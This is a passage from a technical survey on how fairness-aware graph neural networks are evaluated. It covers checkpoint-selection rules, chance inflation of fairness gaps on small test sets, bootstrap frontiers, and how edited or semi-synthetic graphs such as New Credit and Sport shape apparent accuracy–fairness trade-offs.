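Even with fixed settings, one training run can produce many different points on the plot, because the GNN changes slightly with each epoch (one pass through the training data). Researchers save checkpoints during training, compare them on validation data and report the test results of one. On the German graph, changing the rule for choosing that checkpoint can triple the reported gap.

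### Three rules for one model

In 2024, Qian and colleagues found three rules in the published code of fair GNNs:

- Fairest above a floor: discard every epoch whose accuracy or AUC-ROC is below a preset minimum, then take the one with the smallest gaps. FairGNN's code does this.
- Lowest validation loss: take the epoch with the smallest loss on the validation data. Agarwal and colleagues used this rule for NIFTY.
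- Highest validation AUC-ROC: take the epoch that ranks the validation nodes best. Agarwal and colleagues used this rule for FairGNN, which they ran as a comparison.

Some of the difference that Agarwal and colleagues measured between NIFTY and FairGNN may therefore come from the rules. To see how much a rule can matter, Qian and colleagues applied all three to NIFTY on the German graph, with these test results:

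| Rule | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | ΔEO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest above a floor | 62.00 | 2.58 | 0.63 | 69.20 |
| Lowest validation loss | 64.75 | 8.16 | 4.62 | 69.20 |
| Highest validation AUC-ROC | 64.25 | 5.55 | 1.02 | 61.60 |

None of these checkpoints dominates another on AUC-ROC and ΔSP. Plotted together, they would look like a trade-off curve for NIFTY, although nobody changed its strength parameter. The checkpoint with the highest AUC-ROC on validation data has a lower test AUC-ROC than the one with the lowest loss, so the validation results are an imprecise guide to test performance.

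Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison on more graphs and added a rule of their own. Each cell gives AUC-ROC, then ΔSP.

| Method and graph | Fairest above a floor | Lowest loss | Highest AUC-ROC | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIFTY, German | 65.49 / 1.67 | 67.86 / 1.09 | 68.50 / 6.86 | 70.32 / 1.47 |
| NIFTY, Bail | 81.34 / 4.85 | 79.73 / 4.77 | 83.37 / 2.06 | 81.81 / 4.88 |
| NIFTY, Credit | 69.15 / 10.08 | 69.19 / 8.76 | 69.28 / 13.31 | 69.29 / 8.72 |
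| FairGNN, Pokec-z | 73.11 / 1.15 | 73.85 / 1.02 | 73.91 / 1.34 | 73.47 / 0.84 |
| FairGNN, Pokec-n | 73.25 / 8.08 | 73.24 / 8.11 | 73.37 / 8.98 | 73.25 / 8.08 |

On the German graph, the lowest-loss rule gave the largest gap in the first comparison (8.16) and the smallest in the second (1.09). The results have no measure of spread, so they show that the rule can matter but not which rule is fairer. On Credit, the choice of rule moves NIFTY's point almost vertically, with AUC-ROC varying by 0.14 points and ΔSP by 4.6. On the Pokec graphs, ΔSP varies by less than a point.

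### The proposed rule

Qian and colleagues object that the loss and AUC-ROC rules ignore fairness, and that preset floors need adjusting by hand for every dataset. Their own rule sets the floors from the run itself:

1. Find the highest accuracy, AUC-ROC and F1 that any epoch reached on the validation data.
2. Set a floor at 95% of each.
3. Among the epochs that meet all three floors, take the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO on the validation data.
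4. Lower the floors to 94%, then 93%, and so on down to 90%. At each stage, switch to a newly eligible epoch if its sum is smaller.

Here is an invented run with four epochs, all of which meet the floors for accuracy and F1:

| Epoch | Validation AUC-ROC | Share of the best | ΔSP + ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.66 | 94.3% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 98.6% | 9 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 100% | 12 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 91.4% | 2 |

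At the 95% floor, the rule selects epoch 100. It switches to epoch 50 when the floor drops to 94%, and to epoch 200 at 91%. Because the published procedure never stops early, it always ends with the fairest epoch above the 90% floor, and the higher floors can only break ties. If it had stopped at the first floor with an eligible epoch, it would have kept epoch 100.

The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and it is loose for AUC-ROC because random scores already get about 0.50. If the best epoch has an AUC-ROC of 0.70, the floor is 0.63, which allows a checkpoint to lose 35% of the model's advantage over random scores. Adding ΔSP and ΔEO with equal weight is also arbitrary. The F1 floor excludes checkpoints that predict no positives, such as FairGNN's on the NBA graph, but a checkpoint that approves every client in the German dataset can pass all three floors with ΔSP and ΔEO both at zero. The rule's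 main benefit is that it applies equally to every method in a comparison.

### How much the stopping rule matters

Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, measured the effect across eight methods, four GNNs and nine graphs. The three stopping rules kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, the highest F1 or the highest mixed score:

mixed score = accuracy + F1 − 0.5 × (ΔSP + ΔEO)

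Under the mixed score, a checkpoint that is one point worse on both accuracy and F1 is selected only if the sum of its two gaps is more than four points smaller.

Sasaki then used Shapley values to divide the explained variation in each metric among the three choices. A choice's Shapley value is the extra variation it explains when added to the calculation, averaged over every possible order of adding the choices. The synthetic graphs are Credit and Bail, whose edges researchers computed from similarities. The knowledge graphs link people in databases such as Wikidata.

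| Graphs | Metric | Fairness method | GNN | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | AUC-ROC | 44.4% | 51.8% | 3.8% |
| Synthetic | ΔSP | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Synthetic | ΔEO | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| Social | AUC-ROC | 77.2% | 17.7% | 5.1% |
| Social | ΔSP | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Social | ΔEO | 69.1% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| Knowledge | AUC-ROC | 69.7% | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| Knowledge | ΔSP | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |
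| Knowledge | ΔEO | 48.3% | 2.3% | 49.5% |

For ΔSP on knowledge graphs, the stopping rule matters almost as much as the fairness method. Sasaki calls the stopping rule the most important factor for fairness on synthetic and knowledge graphs, but this holds only for ΔEO. On all three kinds of graph, the rule accounts for a much smaller share of the variation in AUC-ROC than in ΔSP or ΔEO, so changing it mostly moves points vertically. The exact shares depend on which rules, methods and GNNs the benchmark included.

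The choice of stopping rule affects some methods more than others. On the synthetic graphs, the standard deviation of the percentage change in ΔSP between stopping rules was 90% for FairSIN and 1,172% for FairGNN. The corresponding standard deviation for AUC-ROC was at most 8% for any method. The ΔSP percentages look extreme partly because many gaps start near zero, where a rise from 0.2 to 2 points is a 900% increase.

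### What happens between epochs

Accuracy and fairness can improve together early in training. In *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness*, Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022) tracked both on link prediction for FairNeigh, a method that adds and removes edges to balance the groups among each node's neighbours. AUC-ROC was lowest and the fairness gaps were largest after a few epochs. Both then improved until about epoch 20, when the gaps levelled off while AUC-ROC kept rising.

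On a plot, the run's early checkpoints would start far from the ideal corner and move towards it, so later checkpoints would dominate them. Fully trained models can still face a trade-off, because this comparison is only between a model and its own unfinished versions. On the citation network Cora, the finished FairNeigh model had a higher AUC-ROC than a plain GCN (0.900 against 0.839) but also a larger parity gap (40.9 points against 37.0).

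The gap can keep changing sharply after accuracy has settled. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks to predict income from US census data. They repeated the same training 50 times on one data split and measured the gap as the average of ΔTPR and ΔFPR. It varied widely between runs, and even between consecutive epochs of one run, while F1 stayed fairly stable. Three methods for reducing bias did not remove the variation.

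Most of the variation in the fairness gap came from the order in which the network saw the training examples. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order and changed only the initial weights, the gap rose and fell at nearly the same epochs in every run, with an average correlation of about 0.94. They attribute this to the network's predictions for the under-represented group, which are less certain and change more easily with the latest updates.

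These experiments did not include GNNs. A GNN that uses all its labelled nodes in every update has no training order to shuffle, but FairDrop and NIFTY change the graph at random during training, which could have a similar effect. If the gap does fluctuate in this way, the epoch that is fairest on the validation data, out of several hundred, is fairest partly by chance, and its gap will tend to be larger on the test data.

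### Small test sets exaggerate gaps

A model with no true gap will still show one on a finite test set. By chance, a few more people in one group will receive positive predictions, and the absolute value in ΔSP turns every such difference into a positive number. If both groups have a true positive prediction rate of r, the expected gap is approximately

expected ΔSP ≈ 0.8 × √[ r (1 − r) × (1/n(A) + 1/n(B)) ]

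where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of test nodes in each group. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two measured rates, and a normally distributed quantity centred on zero has an average size of 0.8 standard deviations.

The German graph has 690 clients in one group and 310 in the other, so a test set of 200 has about 138 and 62. If the true rate of positive predictions is 0.7 in both groups, chance alone produces an expected ΔSP of 5.6 points, or 3.7 points if the rate is 0.9. Merchant and Castillo's nine GCN models, tested on 200 clients, have average gaps of 1.1 to 5.2 points, so we cannot tell from those averages alone whether any of the nine treats the groups differently.

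Qian and colleagues' accuracies on the German dataset are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test clients. The table compares their average gaps with the gaps that chance alone would produce. The positive prediction rates are calculated from the published accuracy and F1, assuming that 70% of the test clients are good risks. The last column uses the formula above.

| Model | Published ΔSP, with spread across runs | Predicted positive | ΔSP expected from chance |
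|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 36.67 ± 11.62 | 72% | 4.9 |
| MLP | 7.25 ± 6.35 | 92% | 3.0 |
| NIFTY | 4.79 ± 1.68 | 87% | 3.7 |
| FairGNN | 1.78 ± 3.15 | 99% | 1.3 |

Only the GCN's gap is clearly too large to be due to chance. FairGNN's gap is 3.0 points smaller than NIFTY's, but we would expect it to be 2.4 points smaller by chance alone, because FairGNN approves nearly everyone.

Chance gaps are larger for ΔEO. With about 100 good risks in one group, 40 in the other and a true positive rate of 90% in both, the expected ΔEO from chance alone is 4.5 points.

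A larger graph reduces chance gaps less if one group is small. A 20% test set from the Credit graph has 6,000 clients but only about 537 from the smaller age group, so at a positive rate of 0.8 the expected gap from chance alone is still 1.4 points. These calculations treat people as independent. If connected nodes tend to receive the same prediction, chance gaps will usually be larger, because the test set contains less information than the same number of independent people would provide.

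### Why averaging over runs does not help

Suppose five runs on different test sets give differences of +6, −4, +2, −5 and +1 points, where a plus sign means group A has the higher rate. The differences average to zero, but their absolute values average to 3.6. Adding more runs would estimate this inflated figure more precisely but would not bring it closer to zero.

If all five runs share one test set, any imbalance in that set affects every run, and so affects their average, because retraining the model does not change who is in it.

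Averaging the signed differences before taking the absolute value would remove most of the bias, but it can hide unfairness. If one trained model strongly favours group A and the next strongly favours group B, the average is near zero even though each model discriminates. It is therefore best to report the signed difference for each run.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same upward bias affects all the common summaries of group differences they examined. They propose subtracting the part of the variation between groups that sampling error explains. For two groups, this amounts to

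corrected gap² = measured gap² − (sampling variance in A + sampling variance in B)

with negative results set to zero. On the 200-client German test set, with positive rates near 0.7, a measured gap of 8 points becomes about 3.9, and a measured gap of 5 points becomes zero.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends giving a confidence interval for each group's rate rather than for a single difference. At a rate of 0.7, the 95% interval is about ±8 points for the larger German group and ±11 for the smaller. The interval for the signed difference between them is about ±14 points, so a measured difference of 5 points is compatible with a true difference anywhere from −9 to +19.

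### The frontier collects lucky results

Choosing the non-dominated points from noisy results favours models that were lucky on both axes. Suppose nine methods all have a true AUC-ROC of 0.70 and a true gap of 4 points. Noise makes each measured AUC-ROC either 0.69 or 0.71, and each measured gap either 3 or 5, with equal probability. A method has a one-in-four chance of landing at 0.71 and 3, where it dominates every method that landed elsewhere. The probability that at least one of the nine does so is

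1 − (3/4)⁹ ≈ 92%

In those cases, every point on the frontier looks better than any method really is. With two methods instead of nine, this would happen 44% of the time. On new test data, the winning methods would on average return to an AUC-ROC of 0.70 and a discrimination value of 4.

Re-measuring the solutions on a frontier can reveal that chance made them look better than they typically are. In simulated experiments on controlling molecules with laser pulses, *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) re-evaluated selected frontier solutions 100 times each. The results scattered around each solution's typical performance, and the original frontier points were outliers on the favourable side.

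Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found related effects on the tabular version of the German credit data. They tried many settings of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and compared them on precision and recall. They chose the frontier on validation data, but on test data some of those models dominated others. The table gives the hypervolume, the area that a frontier dominates up to a fixed reference point, so higher is better. The optimistic figure uses only the chosen models that remain non-dominated on test data, and the pessimistic figure uses the worst of the chosen models.

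| Settings tried | Validation | Test, optimistic | Test, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Increasing the search from 200 to 500 settings improved the validation frontier, but the pessimistic test result fell below its level with 100 settings. A user could therefore have picked a worse model from the larger search.

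Feurer and colleagues call one method better than another only if its pessimistic hypervolume is higher than the other's optimistic hypervolume. By this standard, a linear classifier was better than the random forest after 50 settings, the forest was better after 200, and neither was better after 100 or 500.

### Selecting on validation data

The simplest remedy is to choose the strength parameter, the checkpoint and the frontier on validation data, then measure the chosen models once on the test set. The plot should keep models that are dominated on the test set, because deleting them would again use test data for selection and would most benefit methods that submitted hundreds of models.

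Cattelani and Fortino (2023), in *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms*, correct the scores during the search instead. They were predicting cancer subtypes and survival from as few genes as possible. They run a first search to measure how far models' scores fall on held-out data, then fit a regression that predicts the fall from each model's score, the score's variability and the number of genes. A second search ranks models by their corrected scores. The correction has to differ between models, because subtracting the same amount from every score would not change the ranking. Nobody appears to have tried this on fair GNNs.

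### Pairing the runs

Methods are easier to compare if they use the same data splits and random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random choices in training). The invented AUC-ROC values below are for two methods on the same five splits.

| Split | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| 2 | 66 | 67 | 1 |
| 3 | 73 | 75 | 2 |
| 4 | 68 | 69 | 1 |
| 5 | 71 | 72 | 1 |

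The averages are 69.6 and 70.8, and B is better on every split. The difference has a standard deviation of only 0.4, while each method's own standard deviation is about 3 points, mostly because some splits are harder than others. A table with only each method's mean and standard deviation would therefore make the difference look like chance. Using the same splits for both methods matters more than using the same seeds, because two methods can use the same random numbers for different purposes. The splits usually overlap, so five wins are weaker evidence than wins in five independent experiments.

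### Bootstrap regions and frontier frequency

A bootstrap shows how much a point could move with a different test set. It works as follows:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Draw within each group to keep the group sizes fixed.
2. Recalculate AUC-ROC and the signed gap for every method on this same draw.
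3. Repeat several thousand times and plot the results, which form a cloud around each method's point.
4. Find the frontier in every draw and count how often each method is on it.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 5,000 draws of this kind to put intervals around the results for separate groups, the smallest of which had 42 people in the test set. The trained models stayed fixed, so the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the test data. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that such intervals leave out the uncertainty from the model's training sample. Including it requires retraining on different splits or resampled training data.

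Bootstrapping the absolute gap adds the upward bias a second time, because each resample adds sampling error to the error already in the test set. In Lum and colleagues' simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, ordinary 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. Intervals that corrected for both sources of error contained it more than 99% of the time. The bias is smaller with two groups, and using the signed difference avoids much of it.

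The counts from the fourth step are more informative than a single frontier. Suppose method A's AUC-ROC is 0.01 higher than B's, with a standard error of 0.01 on the difference, and its gap is 1 point smaller, with a standard error of 2 points. A dominates B on the published averages, so the plot shows B off the frontier. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, A has the higher AUC-ROC in 84% of draws and the smaller gap in 69%. A therefore dominates B in only 58% of draws, B dominates A in 5%, and neither dominates in 37%. B is on the frontier in the last two cases, which make up 42% of draws.

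A frequency like this is not the probability that a method is truly on the frontier, and it needs a baseline. If nine methods were equally good and their errors were independent, an average of 2.8 would be on the frontier by chance, so each would appear there about 31% of the time.

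## How the dataset changes the apparent trade-off

Changing only a graph's edges can turn a plot with no trade-off into one with a steep trade-off. In 2024, Qian and colleagues trained the same four models on the Credit graph and on an edited copy, New Credit, which has fewer edges. They reported each model's AUC-ROC and ΔSP on both graphs, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Credit | New Credit |
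|---|---|---|
| MLP | 71.36 / 2.26 | 71.36 / 2.26 |
| GCN | 67.61 / 11.47 | 91.52 / 16.86 |
| FairGNN | 68.99 / 4.41 | 84.27 / 6.76 |
| NIFTY | 68.93 / 8.56 | 76.41 / 6.85 |

On the original graph, the MLP dominates the three GNNs, so the frontier is a single point. The MLP's gap is small partly because most of its runs probably predicted "no default" for everyone, but that does not affect its lead in AUC-ROC. On the edited graph, the frontier runs from the MLP through FairGNN to the GCN. Going from the MLP to the GCN adds 20 points of AUC-ROC and almost 15 points of ΔSP. FairGNN dominates NIFTY, but its ΔSP is only 0.09 points lower and has a standard deviation of 6.93 points.

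### How the edit created the trade-off

Qian and colleagues randomly deleted edges that joined clients with different labels within the larger age group. They report deleting 30,000 edges, but their tables show a drop of 300,000, from 1,421,858 to 1,121,858. That is about 89% of all edges of this type.

The choice of edges depended on the true labels, including those of the test clients, so after the edit a client's neighbours reveal much about that client's label. The shares below come from the published proportions of each edge type.

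| Client | Neighbours with the same label, Credit | New Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger age group, defaulted | 28% | 74% |
| Larger age group, did not default | 84% | 98% |
| Smaller age group, defaulted | 40% | 40% |
| Smaller age group, did not default | 77% | 77% |

The neighbours became much better evidence about the larger group but no better about the smaller one. This probably explains why the GCN's ΔEO rose from 9.61 to 24.27 points while its AUC-ROC improved greatly.

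Qian and colleagues deliberately edited the graph so that its edges would improve predictions and also increase bias. This makes New Credit useful for testing whether a method can use the edges without reproducing the bias. But the trade-off results from this design, and an AUC-ROC of 91.52 on New Credit doesn't show how well a GNN could predict real defaults.

### Edges that repeat the features

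The original Credit edges add little because Agarwal and colleagues connected clients with similar features, and the MLP already uses those features. The same is true of the German and Bail graphs. Researchers call such graphs semi-synthetic because they link real people with artificial edges. The table compares the share of edges that join people with the same label to the share expected from random edges.

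| Graph | Same-label edges | Expected from random edges | AUC-ROC, MLP | AUC-ROC, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.59 | 0.58 | 72.45 | 73.79 |
| Credit | 0.74 | 0.66 | 71.36 | 67.61 |
| Bail | 0.78 | 0.53 | 90.69 | 88.76 |

On the German graph, a client's neighbours are hardly more likely than unconnected clients to have the same label. The Bail result is more surprising, because the GCN does worse than the MLP even though the edges are clearly related to the label. Such edges are useful only if they add information that the features don't already provide.

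Results on New Bail, another edited graph, support this explanation. Qian and colleagues removed 40,000 same-label edges between Black and white defendants and added a similar number of same-label edges within each group. The share of same-label edges stayed at 0.78, but the GCN's AUC-ROC rose from 88.76 to 96.37. The added edges join randomly chosen defendants with the same label, so they contain information about the label that the features lack.

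Qian and colleagues conclude that all six of the popular datasets they tested lack meaningful information in their edges. Their results support this for Credit and Bail, and mostly for German, but not for the three social networks. The GCN had a higher AUC-ROC than the MLP on Pokec-z (74.86 against 70.84), Pokec-n (74.89 against 72.10) and NBA (76.95 against 72.48). It also had a smaller ΔSP on NBA, so it dominates the MLP on that dataset. Their criticism of the fairness methods is better supported, because FairGNN and NIFTY had a lower AUC-ROC than the MLP on both Pokec graphs.

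*DHG-Bench* (2025) later found similar problems in models for hypergraphs, where one edge can join more than two nodes. On the German credit data, an MLP had a parity gap of 1.78 points, while two hypergraph models had gaps of 6.19 and 9.00. The hypergraph models were one to two points more accurate than the MLP, but all three were less accurate than approving every applicant, which gives 70%.

The problem extends beyond fairness research. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares published results on many datasets and finds that graph methods offer no benefit over MLPs on four older datasets (Texas, Cornell, Actor and Wisconsin). Researchers still use such datasets widely. In fair graph learning, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) and Liu, Chung and colleagues (2025) both tested their methods on German, Bail and Credit.

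### Bias that comes from the edges

A fairness method can do very well if the gap comes from the edges and not from the labels. Qian and colleagues built two synthetic graphs of 5,000 nodes to control both sources. Each node's features are noisy signals of its label and its group. In Syn-1, the groups have almost equal base rates, and the bias comes from how often different kinds of node connect:

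- Two negative nodes in the first group have an edge with probability 0.008.
- Two positive nodes in the second group have an edge with probability 0.006.
- Two positive nodes in the first group, or two negative nodes in the second, have an edge with probability 0.004.
- Any other two nodes have an edge with probability 0.001 or 0.002.

The GCN benefits most where nodes with the same label are most densely connected. It correctly classified 95% of the first group's negatives and 92% of the second group's positives, but only 79% of the second group's negatives. It therefore predicted positive outcomes more often in the second group.

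Syn-2 has denser connections among the first group's positives and the second group's negatives, as well as unequal base rates (56% and 45%). Each cell gives AUC-ROC, then ΔSP.

| Model | Syn-1 | Syn-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 87.25 / 1.76 | 78.51 / 10.52 |
| GCN | 94.63 / 10.97 | 86.69 / 22.04 |
| FairGNN | 93.07 / 1.77 | 82.82 / 1.17 |
| NIFTY | 88.52 / 15.77 | 80.10 / 31.87 |

On Syn-1, FairGNN keeps 79% of the GCN's gain in AUC-ROC over the MLP, with almost the same ΔSP as the MLP. Chance would produce a ΔSP of about 2.5 points on a test set of 1,000 nodes, so neither model shows clear evidence of bias. The MLP is on the frontier only because its ΔSP is 0.01 points lower than FairGNN's.

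On Syn-2, FairGNN has both a higher AUC-ROC and a smaller gap than the MLP. The MLP's gap is close to the 11.7-point difference in base rates, and FairGNN removes nearly all of the gap.

NIFTY increased the GCN's ΔSP on both synthetic graphs, but on New German, an edited version of the German graph, it reduced ΔSP from 24.52 to 4.33 points. FairGNN reduced it only to 18.85 on New German. A plot for one dataset is therefore weak evidence about which method will do best on another.

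### When base rates dominate the plot

The Sport graph, also from Qian and colleagues, shows how a large difference in base rates affects the plot. Its nodes are 3,508 professional basketball and baseball players, and its edges are Twitter follows. The task is to predict a player's sport from tweets, with race as the sensitive attribute. By the published counts, 92% of the white players and 7% of the Black players play baseball, the positive label.

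| Model | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 73.46 | 30.44 | 9.00 |
| GCN | 98.67 | 81.13 | 3.46 |
| FairGNN | 98.71 | 78.49 | 2.21 |
| NIFTY | 96.84 | 70.21 | 4.12 |

The trade-off from the MLP to NIFTY to FairGNN is extremely steep when ΔSP is on the vertical axis. There is no trade-off with ΔEO, because FairGNN has both the highest AUC-ROC and the smallest ΔEO.

A perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 85.5 points, because that is the difference between the base rates. A model with equal positive rates for both groups at every threshold could reach an AUC-ROC of at most 0.63 here, by the formula for the highest AUC-ROC under parity. It would have to classify many basketball players as baseball players, with no clear benefit to anyone.

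A horizontal line at the base-rate difference would help readers interpret any plot of ΔSP. On the Occupation graph, which links psychologists and computer scientists on Twitter, the base rates for the two genders differ by 33.5 points. All four models have a ΔSP between 20.9 and 25.2 points, so their predictions differ less between genders than the true labels do. On Syn-1, the base rates differ by less than 1 point, and almost all of the GCN's ΔSP would be above the line.

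### Homophily is more than one number

Homophily can refer to labels or to the sensitive attribute, and the two affect a plot differently. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) describes a synthetic graph generator that sets the two separately.

A graph's average also hides differences between its nodes. Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, define a node's local homophily as the share of its neighbours that have the same label. They analyse a simple linear GNN trained on data in which label and group always coincide. It then scores two nodes with the same label but different groups, and the expected difference between their scores is proportional to

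[ 1 + d (2h(t) − 1) ] / [ 1 + d (2h − 1) ]

Here d is the number of neighbours, h(t) is the local homophily of the two nodes, and h is the homophily of the whole graph. With ten neighbours and h = 0.8, the ratio is:

| Local homophily of the two nodes | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | −1.29 |

Loveland and Koutra conclude from this formula that treatment diverges as nodes move away from the graph's average. The ratio only partly supports this, because treatment already differs for typical nodes. Moving moderately away from the average can shrink that difference, and moving far away can reverse it.

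They also tested seven GNNs on three graphs of real users:

- Tolokers-Fair links crowdsourcing workers, and the model predicts who receives a ban. The groups are English speakers and others.
- Pokec-Fair uses the Slovak social network behind Pokec-z, but the model predicts one of five jobs and the sensitive attribute is gender.
- FB-Penn94-Fair links students on Facebook, and the model predicts one of five majors, again with gender as the sensitive attribute.

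The figures below are GNN results minus an MLP's, in percentage points. The first two columns of numbers give the difference for a GCN on ordinary test data. The last gives the average change in the seven GNNs' ΔSP, relative to the MLP's, when most test nodes have levels of local homophily that are rare in training.

| Graph | F1, GCN minus MLP | ΔSP, GCN minus MLP | Change in ΔSP on unusual nodes |
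|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | +6 | −2 | +8.6 |
| Pokec-Fair | +2 | −34 | +13.6 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | +2 | +6 | −3.4 |

On Pokec-Fair, the GCN has a far smaller gap than the MLP, the opposite of what Dai and Wang found on Pokec-z. Which model has the smaller gap can therefore differ even between datasets from the same social network, depending on the task, the users and the sensitive attribute. On unusual nodes in Pokec-Fair, the GCN's advantage over the MLP fell from 34 points to 22, but its gap was still much smaller than the MLP's.

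Loveland and Koutra rewired each graph twice, using the labels, to separate homophily from the other differences between these graphs. Testing on unusual nodes raised ΔSP by an average of 8.8 points in the versions where most neighbours share a label, and lowered it by 5.4 points in the versions where most neighbours have different labels.

Attribute homophily can hide differences as well. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) notes that different mixing patterns between a majority and a minority can give similar overall homophily. Suppose two graphs each have 1,000 edges, of which 100 join the two groups, so both have a homophily ratio of 0.9:

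| Edges within the majority | Edges within the minority | Minority members' neighbours from their own group |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 67% |
| 880 | 20 | 29% |

On average, most of a minority member's neighbours belong to the minority in the first graph and to the majority in the second, so message passing would affect the minority very differently in the two graphs. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) reports that other structural features of a graph still affect the fairness of link prediction when homophily is held constant.

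Real datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the plot. *FairCAT-generated datasets for benchmarking fairness-aware GNNs* (2026) provides synthetic graphs that vary one factor at a time. One series varies the split between the groups from 50/50 to 90/10, and another varies the correlation between the sensitive attribute and another feature from 0.05 to 0.95.

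### Misinformation on Reddit and Twitter

Neo and colleagues built their two graphs, together called FairGAD, because earlier fairness datasets for anomaly detection had artificial edges. On Twitter, an edge means that one user follows another. On Reddit, an edge joins two users who posted in the same forum within 24 hours, so it records shared activity but not necessarily contact.

The sensitive attribute and the misinformation label both come from the links users shared. Users count as right-leaning if they posted more links to right-leaning sites than to left-leaning ones. Misinformation spreaders make up 13.7% of the users in the Reddit graph and 6.7% in the Twitter graph.

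The label and the sensitive attribute both depend on how published lists classify websites. If the lists classify a site as both right-leaning and a source of misinformation, each link to it counts towards both the label and the sensitive attribute. The relationship between politics and misinformation in these graphs therefore depends partly on the lists.

Neo and colleagues report correlations between political leaning and the label of 0.802 on Reddit and 0.896 on Twitter, but readers cannot use these figures to calculate the base rates of the two political groups. The same table gives a correlation of 0.462 for the German dataset, while Qian and colleagues' group counts imply an ordinary correlation of only 0.08 between gender and credit risk. The reported figures therefore either measure something else or contain an error.

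The table shows the four detectors on Reddit, with and without Fairwalk.

| Detector | AUC-ROC | ΔEO | AUC-ROC with Fairwalk | ΔEO with Fairwalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGOD | 0.721 | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.295 |
| DOMINANT | 0.608 | 0.057 | 0.518 | 0.025 |
| CoNAD | 0.608 | 0.055 | 0.517 | 0.028 |
| CoLA | 0.453 | 0.177 | 0.502 | 0.003 |

VGOD ranks users best, but its gap is more than eight times DOMINANT's. VGOD, VGOD with Fairwalk and DOMINANT lie almost exactly on a straight line, with ΔEO rising by about 0.037 for each extra 0.01 of AUC-ROC. When Neo and colleagues trained the detectors with fairness penalties, most of the results were again close to a line, and none was near the ideal corner. Deleting political leaning from the features barely changed the results of the three detectors that were better than random.

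A line through so few detectors is weak evidence of a general law. The line also cannot extend below an AUC-ROC of about 0.59, where it reaches a gap of zero. The four detectors below that score have gaps from 0.003 to 0.177, and the least accurate, CoLA, has the largest.

Changing the sensitive attribute moves the points vertically. Neo and colleagues repeated the measurements on the Twitter dataset with gender and age, which they inferred from users' profiles and tweets. AUC-ROC stayed about the same because the edges and features did not change.

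| Detector | ΔEO, politics | ΔEO, gender | ΔEO, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGOD | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| DOMINANT | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| CoNAD | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| CoLA | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

VGOD has the largest gap for all three attributes, but its gap for age is half its gap for politics. A plot for one attribute gives little information about how a detector treats groups defined by other attributes.

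### The point that random scores reach

Random scores have an AUC-ROC of 0.5 and no systematic gap between groups, because they don't depend on the label or the group. On Reddit, CoLA with Fairwalk is almost exactly at this point.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' results on German credit data include the same pattern. FairGNN and FairDrop failed to learn, and both have an AUC-ROC of 50.00 and a ΔSP of 0.00, while an MLP has 78.88 and 18.07. A plot would still appear to show a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the MLP has the higher AUC-ROC and the two fairness methods have the lower ΔSP.

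Anyone can also move a model towards the random point. Pick a random share w of the nodes and replace each one's score with a random draw from the model's full list of scores. At a fixed threshold, the expected results are

AUC-ROC(w) = (1 − w) × AUC-ROC + w × 0.5

Δ(w) = (1 − w) × Δ

where Δ is the signed difference behind either ΔSP or ΔEO. The gap shrinks in proportion because the new scores give both groups the same rate of positive predictions. AUC-ROC moves in a straight line because the new scores have the same overall distribution as the old ones.

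A useful fairness method should do better than this line. VGOD with Fairwalk does, with a ΔEO of 0.295 at an AUC-ROC of 0.673. Replacing 22% of VGOD's scores would give the same AUC-ROC but a ΔEO of 0.369. Fairwalk looks worse with DOMINANT, where the measured ΔEO was 0.025 at an AUC-ROC of 0.518. Replacing 83% of DOMINANT's scores would give the same AUC-ROC with an expected ΔEO of about 0.01, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

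On New Credit, FairGNN is well below the line. Adding noise to the GCN until its AUC-ROC fell to FairGNN's 84.27 would leave its ΔSP at 13.9 points, about twice FairGNN's 6.76.

### Nine graphs and 96 configurations

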